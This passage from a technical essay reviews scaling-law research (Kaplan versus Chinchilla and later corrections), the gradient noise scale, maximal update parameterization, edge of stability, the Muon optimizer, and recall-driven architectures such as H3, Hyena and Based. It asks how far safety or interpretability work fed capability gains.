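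By the formula, the loss above the floor falls only as C^−0.18 when a developer divides compute well, so the small difference in calculated loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A well-divided run could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly half its compute. The difference in test scores was large for the time. On average, 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

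Not all of this improvement came from the new division of compute. Chinchilla also used a different version of the Adam optimizer, stored its parameters more precisely during training and was trained on a slightly different mixture of text. When DeepMind compared the two setups in a 680-million-parameter model, the newer one was clearly better. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. The researchers therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

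A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio and main settings, and the smaller model finished with a lower loss. At Gopher's scale they had only the two runs to compare.

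The analysis also used compute. Each of the largest fixed-budget runs took about 0.5% as much as training Gopher, and there were hundreds of smaller runs. But a developer needs to do this analysis only occasionally and can apply the result to many models, so the compute it uses is much easier to recover than the compute used to measure the internals of each new model.

### Why the two studies disagreed

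Two studies from 2024 found that OpenAI's step-size schedule accounts for little of the disagreement between its results and those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the schedule because OpenAI used the same long one for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Their explanation is plausible, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still gives a version of it.

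Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one choice at a time, using more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent at which the best model size grows with compute on one of their two datasets.

| Setup, with each correction added to the ones above it | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
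| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the step-size schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant step size after warmup | 0.50 |

OpenAI's compute estimates left out the output layer, which computes a score for every token. In Porian and colleagues' models, that layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in a large model but about 90% in the smallest.

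During warmup, the step size gradually rises from a low initial value. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many small models would have reached their compute-optimal stopping point before the warmup ended, so they needed extra data to get through it. This made small models appear to need a lot of data, and made the best model size appear to rise steeply with compute. OpenAI also used batches of about half a million tokens for most of its runs, so the smallest compute-optimal runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

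Matching the schedule to the length of each run, which DeepMind thought essential, lowered the exponent by only 0.03. In the last setup, the researchers removed this matching, and their result still agreed with DeepMind's. A falling step size lowers the loss but barely changes how a developer should divide compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from DeepMind's formula and worked out what OpenAI would have found if it were true. Embeddings make up much of a small model but very little of a large one, so when a model grows from about 20 million parameters to 10 billion, its total size rises 500-fold, but its size without embeddings rises about 1,000-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. Over OpenAI's range of sizes, this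 alone gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. Pearce and Song then trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings left out.

Pearce and Song set out to explain the figure of 0.73, which OpenAI had already adjusted for its large batches. Porian and colleagues had more to explain because they started from the unadjusted figure of 0.88, and only they identified the problem with the warmup. Both studies attribute much of the error to how OpenAI counted parameters or compute in small models.

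OpenAI's curves had fitted its own data very well, which illustrates Biderman and colleagues' warning that researchers can make good predictions without understanding what drives them. The errors mattered most in small models, and developers used the result to plan models more than a hundred times larger than any in the study. The paper showed developers how reliably scale would help, but it also led them to waste some of their compute for about two years. Pearce and Song write that the mistake led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently.

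### A replication of the DeepMind formula

DeepMind's study also had an error. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while its other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, because they didn't have DeepMind's data.

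The formula did not fit these points well, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also mistakenly averaged the errors of the individual runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

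The fault also made the results look far too certain. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected formula gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other methods.

The rule has held up well since. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those implied by the designs it listed. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. They then deliberately added errors to the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but not how it varied with compute, while adding a constant made it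 rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect to adding a constant, which helps explain why OpenAI's decision to leave them out distorted its results so much.

### What developers did with the results

Pearce and Song credit Chinchilla with starting a trend towards smaller models trained on more data. The Cerebras-GPT models are an example.

Developers also use scaling laws to check that a large run is going as planned. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes predicting GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with an irreducible loss term to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run began and without using any of its results, was very accurate. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI's engineers needed to predict the large model's behavior from small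 ones.

Developers now often depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. According to Alibaba, its 2025 Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which is more than 4,000 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so a smaller model with more training can be cheaper overall.

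Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. That would take 30% more training compute. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model would use 70 billion fewer operations per token and make up for its extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

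Both research groups had considered this. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model can be useful when running costs matter, and estimated that a model at 60% of the best size needs only about 20% more compute to train. Hoffmann and colleagues listed lower running costs among Chinchilla's main advantages. Training far past 20 tokens per parameter is therefore consistent with the 2022 result, because developers who do so are using the same kind of formula to minimize a different cost.

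Researchers still disagree about how much the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that better data favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues studied one of the same datasets and got a result much closer to DeepMind's. They suspect DeepSeek had repeated some of its text. They also note that all this work is limited to predicting the loss from initial training and does not directly measure what a model can do.

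### Why researchers did this work

The claim about capability externalities concerns research done for safety, so the researchers' motives matter as well as their results. Most of their published reasons are practical. Hestness and colleagues wanted to know how to improve products, whether to collect more data and how much computing power to plan for. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to use small experiments to design large models, and hoped to encourage a theory that would explain their formula. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that developers can usually train a very large model only once, so they need to choose its size well. They tested Chinchilla for bias and toxic language and called for care with large datasets, but did not give these concerns as reasons for the study.

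The OpenAI paper is less explicit. Its introduction presents an open question about how performance depends on size, data and compute. Its discussion recommends larger models, better ways to train them across many processors, and a search for a theory. Neither part mentions safety.

Some of the people involved did care about safety. Amodei had published on the subject since 2016. In 2021, he and three of his nine co-authors on the paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, helped found Anthropic, which presents itself as a company focused on AI safety. The paper also thanks Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, both known for their work on risks from advanced AI, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah for discussions and comments.

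These careers and contacts make a safety motive for the OpenAI study possible, but they don't establish one. People who work on safety also do other research, and founding a company in 2021 is weak evidence about the purpose of a study finished by January 2020.

Funding is not decisive evidence either. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges support for Kaplan from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has long funded AI safety work. But that was a later paper on the theory of scaling, and a funder's reasons for supporting research may differ from the researcher's reasons for doing it.

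Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, have both since said that the discovery of scaling laws led them to pursue rapid progress through much larger models. This is good evidence that scaling laws sped up capabilities, but it doesn't show whether anyone originally studied them for the sake of safety.

### Scaling without looking inside

The researchers needed to know the number of parameters and tokens, the amount of compute and the final loss, but they didn't have to inspect a model's components. Even the corrections of 2024 came from counting parameters and operations properly and choosing better training settings. OpenAI's finding that a network's shape hardly matters made its internal structure seem even less relevant.

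OpenAI's results contained one trace of that structure. The curve of loss against compute has a visible lump where two-layer networks overtake one-layer networks, perhaps partly because an ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads. Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of the fit and described the rest of the curve well with a power law, without having to explain the lump.

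Compute-optimal scaling is therefore strong evidence that understanding training can improve capabilities, but it is evidence about interpretability only under the broad definition. Even then, the published reasons for the work do not show that it was safety research.

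## How optimization research turned understanding into training recipes

A developer who has used a scaling law to choose a model's size still has to choose the batch size, the step size and the optimizer. Research on these choices produced the gradient noise scale and the maximal update parameterization, which both led to training recipes. It also identified the edge of stability, which apparently hasn't led to one yet. Developers adopted the Muon optimizer before anyone could fully explain its success. Of these four, only the noise scale came with a published argument about safety.

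### The gradient noise scale

Larger batches let developers spread training over more processors and finish sooner. By 2018, researchers were using batches of up to 64,000 images to train image classifiers, and batches of over a million observations to train a system that played the video game Dota 2. They found the largest useful batch size for each task by trial and error. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to predict it.

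A batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, which would take all the data to calculate. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so adding examples helps a lot. In a very large batch it is already accurate, and adding examples wastes compute. The gradient noise scale indicates where one situation gives way to the other:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters. If the variance is 50 and the squared length is 0.05, the noise scale is 1,000 examples. At that batch size, the average squared error of the gradient estimate equals |G|².

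The formula simplifies a longer one, tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG), in which the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. McCandlish and colleagues derived the longer version by treating the loss as a parabola and asking how much a single step could lower it. With a batch of B examples and the best step size, the answer is

improvement = (improvement with a perfect gradient) / (1 + noise scale / B)

A batch equal to the noise scale therefore achieves half of what a perfect gradient would. The two versions agree if the loss curves equally in every direction, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. They mostly used the short version because measuring it takes almost no computation. When several processors share a batch, noise makes the gradient on each processor longer, on average, than the gradient for the whole batch, and the researchers used the difference to measure the noise.

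Adding up such steps over a whole run gives a trade-off between time and data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

A run takes S steps and E examples to reach a chosen loss. S approaches its minimum, S_min, when batches are very large, and E approaches its minimum, E_min, when they are very small. Plotting E against S across batch sizes gives a hyperbola. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which the theory predicts is roughly equal to the noise scale averaged over the run.

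In the 2018 experiments, a language model had a critical batch size of about 100,000 tokens and a noise scale of about 150,000. Suppose that such a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 1 billion tokens to reach some loss. The hyperbola then gives these options:

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 100,000 (critical) | 20,000 | 2 billion |
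| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 11 billion |

At the critical batch size, a training run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. A batch ten times larger would cut the steps by 45% but use 5.5 times as much compute. The noise scale therefore helps a developer decide how much extra compute to use to finish training sooner, but it doesn't make training more compute-efficient.

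Across tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota 2, the useful batch size varied by about six orders of magnitude, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of ten. The prediction was least accurate for a network that compressed and reconstructed pictures of house numbers, where the noise scale averaged 2 images but the critical batch size was 40. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for such differences. The noise scale typically rose at least tenfold during training, and it depended on a model's size mainly through the loss the model had reached.

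Large batches were therefore in use before the theory. The theory added a measurement that could replace much of the searching, and OpenAI reported using it for GPT-3.

The paper gives mostly practical reasons for the work, such as knowing the right batch size before training in a new domain. In OpenAI's blog post *How AI training scales* (2018), the same three researchers also wrote that "faster training makes more powerful models possible." They expected more powerful models to tolerate larger batches, which would remove one potential limit on the growth of AI. They concluded that capabilities might increase rapidly within a few years, that this made safety research urgent, and that measures like the noise scale could help people foresee what AI systems would be like and plan policy.

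This is better evidence of a safety motive than anything in the published reasons for compute-optimal scaling. But the safety benefit was foresight, whose value depended on what others did with the forecast, while the capabilities benefit was direct and the researchers described it openly. It is fair to call the noise scale only partly a capability externality, because faster training was one of the aims.

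### Corrections to the noise scale

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on random batches, but developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) found that Adam has a much larger critical batch size than plain gradient descent. A formula that ignores the optimizer is therefore only a rough guide.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit on batch size directly. They continued training from checkpoints of two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes. After 2 billion more tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one. This limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens per batch. The noise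 scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model didn't clearly follow the same trend.

"Critical Batch Size Revisited" measured how the largest batch size that doesn't harm training changes over a run, then used the measurements to set a training schedule. Training of a 1-billion-parameter model began with a small batch, which was doubled twice as the limit rose. The run took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

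*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller error than Merrill and colleagues did, using 433 training runs. The noise scale followed the overall trend of the critical batch size, but it was too low for models that generate text or images and too high for image classifiers. McCandlish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues accept any batch size from which the loss recovers, so their limit is closer to the largest batch that doesn't spoil training. Aach and colleagues set the limit where doubling the batch size falls more than 20% short of the expected reduction in steps. The original prediction was about efficiency, so the gap of several orders of magnitude probably overstates how badly it failed.

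Other researchers are trying to repair the theory. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) derives new versions of the noise scale for other optimizers. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) points out that relying on any single number is a problem, because directions with different curvature and noise can favour different rules for changing the batch size.

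Developers can also avoid measuring noise altogether. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and not with the size of the model, and Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached a similar conclusion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how a team can use such a result. For a run of D tokens, its rule begins with

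critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 10 billion tokens, the fitted scaling law gives a critical batch size of about 1.15 million. The researchers subtract 20% as a safety margin and round down to a power of two, which gives 524,288. The idea of a critical batch size has lasted better than the formula meant to predict it, which this recipe replaces with the scaling law.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

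The best step size usually has to be found by trial, which is expensive for a large model. Developers would like to find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but this fails when the network is set up in the standard way. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at different widths (the number of units in each hidden layer). The best step size changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

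They explain why with a very small kind of network. It multiplies a number x by each of n weights u, multiplies each result by a second weight v, and adds up the products. In the standard setup, each u starts at a typical size of 1 and each v at 1/√n. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the output has a moderate size at any width. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 then adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the error. The output changes by approximately

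θ × (sum of the u² + sum of the v²) × x ≈ θ(n + 1)x

The squares are all positive, so nothing cancels. For a given θ, the change is about a hundred times larger at a width of 10,000 than at a width of 100.

Shrinking the step size for the whole network would keep the output from changing too much, but then the u weights would hardly change. The maximal update parameterization instead scales each layer separately. In this network, it starts each v at a typical size of 1/n, divides the step size for v by n, and multiplies the step size for u by n. The output then changes by about 2θx at any width, and both layers contribute equally.

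The general rule comes from studying what happens as a network's width goes to infinity, as Yang and Hu did in 2021. According to Simon and colleagues, they found that any way of scaling the settings that avoids both explosion and triviality leads to one of two limits: either the network's internal representations stay as they were at the start, or they change as the network learns. The maximal update parameterization gives the second limit. If training approaches a definite limit as a network widens, the best step size should approach a limit too, and a moderately wide network may already be close to it.

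Under the resulting recipe, a developer who increases the width of a transformer trained with Adam from 256 to 4,096 divides the step size for the hidden layers by 16, leaves the step size for the input embeddings unchanged, and makes a few similar changes to the starting weights and the attention calculation.

#### The savings

Yang and colleagues tested the recipe on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters, using 7% as much compute as the final run. Trying one alternative setting in a full run of the large model would have taken about as much compute as the final run itself. The trained large model was comparable on tests to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

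That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings, because the new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic than the original. The researchers retrained the original 6.7-billion-parameter model as a control, but later found they had given it the wrong form of attention. The new model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for the control, and some of that difference may not come from tuning.

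A smaller translation experiment gives a cleaner comparison. For the same amount of compute, the researchers could test 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score on a standard measure of translation quality was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. When they transferred settings under the standard parameterization, training broke down. The main benefit of transfer was reliability. The two methods' best results were almost the same, but the poorer searches did noticeably worse with direct tuning.

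#### Theory before practice

The theory clearly came before the method here. The paper is the fifth in a series, and Yang and colleagues call it the first major practical benefit of the earlier ones. In the introduction, they justify the method by saying that tuning takes less compute, models perform better and moving from small experiments to large models is easier, but they don't mention safety.

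Simon and colleagues point out that the theory implies the best settings converge as models widen, but not how quickly. If everything converged quickly, the small model would perform as well as the large one and there would be no reason to train the large one. The recipe is useful only because the best step size settles at a much smaller width than the loss does, and the theory of infinite width doesn't explain this difference. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of a network stabilize quickly and largely determine its best settings, but they still regard the explanation as incomplete.

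The recipe also doesn't work reliably for settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Settings transfer less well to deeper models than to wider ones, and several groups have since extended the theory to cover depth.

Researchers still use the method. Aach and colleagues used it for all their runs and found that models of different widths then had about the same noise scale at the same loss. A developer might therefore be able to carry a batch size as well as a step size from a small model to a large one.

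The theory concerns what happens inside a network, since it describes how much the signals in each layer change. But it distinguishes layers by their shape and position, not by what they compute, so it belongs with learning mechanics and falls outside the narrow and developmental definitions.

### Why sharpness stops at the edge of stability

At the edge of stability, the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss in any direction) has risen to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays there. Simon and colleagues write that nobody has a quantitative explanation of this rise for realistic networks. Researchers understand much better why the rise stops.

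Above this threshold, training on a parabola would diverge, but in a real network the curvature varies from place to place. Near any point, the loss is roughly

L(θ) + ½ S(θ) x²

where x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, θ is the position in the other directions, and S is the sharpness. When S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and x swings back and forth with growing size. But gradient descent also lowers the loss by moving θ to where S is smaller, and this push grows with x². Eventually the swings are large enough to bring S back below 2/η. They then die down, the push fades, and S can start to rise again.

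For example, with a step size of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1. After ten steps, the swings are 2.6 times as large and the push is almost 7 times as strong. At a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the swings shrink. Simon and colleagues credit Damian and others (2022) with the general account of this self-correction.

A 2025 analysis by Jeremy Cohen, who led the 2021 study, and others describes the average path instead of every swing. The swings in x cancel out over time, but their squares do not. In the simplest case, with one unstable direction, the average path follows

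dθ/dt = −∇L − ½ σ² ∇S

where σ² is the average of x², and is just large enough to keep S at 2/η. Gradient descent therefore behaves like a smooth process that lowers the loss while paying a penalty for sharpness. The researchers extended this description to several other optimizers, and according to Simon and colleagues its predictions closely match the training of realistic networks. It also gives a clear meaning to the step size in this setting, because a larger step size sets a lower ceiling on sharpness.

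There is little sign that research on the edge of stability has improved training in practice. To show that theory is already useful, Simon and colleagues list scaling laws, the transfer of settings between models, theoretically motivated optimizers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its data. They don't list the edge of stability, although Cohen is one of them and would presumably know of a practical success. The omission is reasonable evidence that any gains have been small, though it doesn't prove that there were none.

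Their open problems suggest why. The analysis uses the whole dataset at every step, and no one has fully extended it to the small random batches that developers use. No one knows how limiting the sharpness affects what a network learns, or why it sometimes improves performance on new data. An engineer who knows that η sets a ceiling on sharpness still doesn't know which ceiling is best. People had been training networks successfully for decades before anyone noticed the pattern, and so far the explanation has mostly not changed how they do it. Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to want a theory of training in general, but they don't make that argument for this result in particular.

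### Muon

Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon, which Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats each matrix of weights as a unit. It keeps a running total of the matrix's gradients, in which older ones fade. This total is itself a matrix, and any matrix is a combination of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal through a short series of matrix multiplications and uses the result as the update. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, an ordinary update moves the weights 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves them about equally far along both. Developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings and some smaller sets of parameters.

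This update follows from limiting how much a step may change a matrix's output, whatever the input. When steps are small, the one with equal strengths lowers the loss fastest within that limit. If the limit applies to each entry of the matrix instead, the best step uses only the sign of each gradient, which is similar to what Adam does. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* analyses both kinds of step in this way.

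Simon and colleagues count Muon among the theoretically motivated optimizers, and the principle justifies the form of the update. It doesn't show which limit suits a neural network, so nobody could have deduced from it that Muon would beat Adam. Simon and colleagues also list as an open problem why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent does. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (June 2026) was still investigating this question, partly by switching from Muon to AdamW, the standard version of Adam, late in a run.

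#### Independent comparisons

Muon's reputation depends on experiments, most of which favour it:

| Comparison | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the compute-optimal amount of text | 2.943 | 2.895 |
| Loss with eight times as much text | 2.801 | 2.738 |
| Training loss of a small language model, using a variant of Muon | 3.250 | 3.156 |

The first two rows come from *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) and the last from *IMU-1* (2026). They allow a rough check of the common claim that Muon reaches the same loss as AdamW in half the steps. With AdamW, eight times as much text lowered the loss by 0.142, or about 0.047 per doubling. With the smaller amount of text, Muon's loss was 0.048 lower than AdamW's, which is worth roughly one doubling, or a little less, since the first doubling probably helps more than the later ones. The claim is therefore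 plausible if training is measured in steps or amount of text.

Muon's advantage is less secure when measured by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on two small language models and two image classifiers, starting each pair of runs from the same initial weights. Muon won every comparison with equal data. With equal training time, it still won on images but lost on language, because its standard implementation took up more than half of the training time. Although the study didn't test this, the overhead should matter less in large runs, since the work of equalizing a matrix depends on the size of the matrix and not on the number of tokens in the batch.

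Muon was also harder to tune. With one randomly chosen combination of settings, the expected shortfall from the best available result was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. A comparison that tunes both optimizers carefully doesn't measure this difference.

#### Use in large models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Chinese developers used Muon to train several leading open models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its loss. These choices are good evidence that Muon works at scale, because developers would be unlikely to risk such expensive runs on an optimizer they distrusted. Measuring how much compute Muon saves at that scale would still require a matching run with AdamW.

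A team can choose an optimizer by measuring its effects, without knowing why it works. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how a smaller project did this for Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese language models. After reading promising reports about Muon, the team trained two pilot models on about 25 billion tokens each, one with AdamW alone and one with Muon for most of the weights. With Muon, the size of the gradient fluctuated less than half as much from step to step. Based on this result, the team used Muon for the full run, citing stability and efficiency.

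## Interpretability findings used to design models

Some designers have changed a model's architecture because of something researchers found inside an earlier model. Potts thinks this happens often. In his oldest example, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better classifier. He also says the discovery of induction heads led to H3 and Based, two alternatives to the standard transformer.

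The claim that an interpretability finding was used to design a model can mean that a paper acknowledges the finding, that a step in the design depended on it, or that a leading model uses the result. An acknowledgement is easy to check, but only use in leading models directly affects what the most capable systems can do.

### Two recall tasks and the H3 layer

In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the passage's length. A state space model avoids this by carrying a fixed-length list of numbers, called the state, from one token to the next:

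new state = A × (old state) + B × (current input)

output = C × (new state) + D × (current input)

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same at every token, so the layer cannot choose which tokens to store based on their content. In 2022 such models were clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why.

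In the induction task, a special marker appears in the middle of a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then one of the letters again. If the letter is "a", the answer is 2. Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that this ability accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

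Two earlier state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens in different places. They designed a layer called H3 to do both:

output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are signals calculated from the current token, as in attention. "Shift" is a state space model whose state is a list of the most recent inputs, and "diagonal" is one whose state can hold information for the whole passage. Suppose one part of the layer handles the letter "a". When the model reads the 2, the shift model outputs a 1 because the previous token was "a", and multiplying by this 1 lets the 2 into the diagonal model's state. When the model reads the 4, the previous token was "c", so the product is zero and the 4 isn't stored. At the final "a", Q is 1, so the layer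 outputs the stored 2.

This is close to how an induction circuit works, with the shift component in the role of the head that records the previous token. The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
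|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Not applicable |

H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and a transformer, which is good evidence that the two tasks had exposed a real weakness. The layer looks less important in the last column, where two layers of ordinary attention were present and H3 was only 0.2 points better than Gated State Spaces, presumably because a little attention supplies the same abilities.

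Fu and colleagues' larger models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, were all hybrids of this kind. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. But another group had trained GPT-Neo, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the H3 layer. On a set of language tests, a small model made only of H3 layers averaged 40.4%, a GPT-Neo model of the same size averaged 50.8%, and the hybrid averaged 53.9%.

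The design of H3 clearly depended on the two tasks, but interpretability research was only partly responsible for them. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper by Ba and others, published years before anyone described induction heads. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to think that recall mattered in large language models and described a mechanism that performs it. The faster method of computing long convolutions, which made it practical to train the larger H3 models, was separate engineering work.

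### Hyena and a test that became too easy

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, took the approach further in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). To find a layer that could replace attention altogether, they compared designs on what they called "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", which included recall, counting and simple arithmetic. They made the tests harder by using longer sequences and a larger vocabulary.

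The resulting layer, Hyena, alternates long convolutions with gating. The convolution adds up earlier inputs, each weighted according to how far back it is, and gating multiplies the result by a signal from the current token. H3 is a special case with two rounds. With 30 possible tokens and sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% of the recall questions right and H3 got 0.6%. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity on ordinary text, using nearly a fifth less compute.

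However, the tests gave too favourable a picture. In *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), a group that included Poli and two designers of H3 trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. Models based on gating and convolutions were still worse than transformers. On average, 82% of the gap came from 6.4% of tokens. These tokens completed a pair that had appeared earlier in the passage but was rare in the training data, such as "Rice" after "Tim" in an article that had mentioned Tim Rice. On such tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, and a Hyena model twenty times its size had 3.43.

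Hyena and H3 were weak at the skill their designers had tested. Arora and colleagues explain this discrepancy by the older test's design. Each sequence in that test had one question, always in the same place, and usually fewer than 50 possible tokens. Real text requires many acts of recall, at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. A convolution's weights depend on distance and not on content, so they cannot adapt to each new distance.

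They therefore designed a harder test with many questions and 8,192 possible tokens. Transformers with a width of 64 solved it at every sequence length tried. The convolutional models stayed below 90% accuracy unless their width was at least the sequence length.

To check the explanation, Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a convolutional model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. In a model with about 360 million parameters, this lowered the perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, close to a transformer's 9.44. Attention at randomly chosen tokens didn't help. The experiment shows that recall was the missing ability. They found the problem by splitting the loss by type of token, which doesn't require looking inside a model, so the correction relied less on interpretability than the original tests did.

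### Based and the memory needed for recall

The same group then asked how much a model can recall with a given amount of memory. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a state can solve the harder recall test only if that state grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, so a fixed-size state is eventually too small. Attention avoids this limit because its memory grows with every token, but this growth also makes it slow at generating long texts.

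Their architecture, Based, combines two cheap forms of attention. Ordinary attention gives an earlier token a weight proportional to e^(q·k), where q comes from the current token and k from the earlier one. The model has to keep every k, because it cannot calculate these weights from a summary. Based uses the approximation

e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2

which lets the model add up the contributions of all earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. This approximation is too imprecise for exact comparisons between neighbouring tokens, so Based also applies exact attention to the most recent 64 or so.

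The models in the table have about 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Mamba, the main comparison, is a state space model from late 2023 in which the update to the state depends on the current token.

| Model | Perplexity | Common-sense tests | Extracting facts from documents | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 47.6% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
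| Based | 7.43 | 46.7% | 24.4% | 24.3 |
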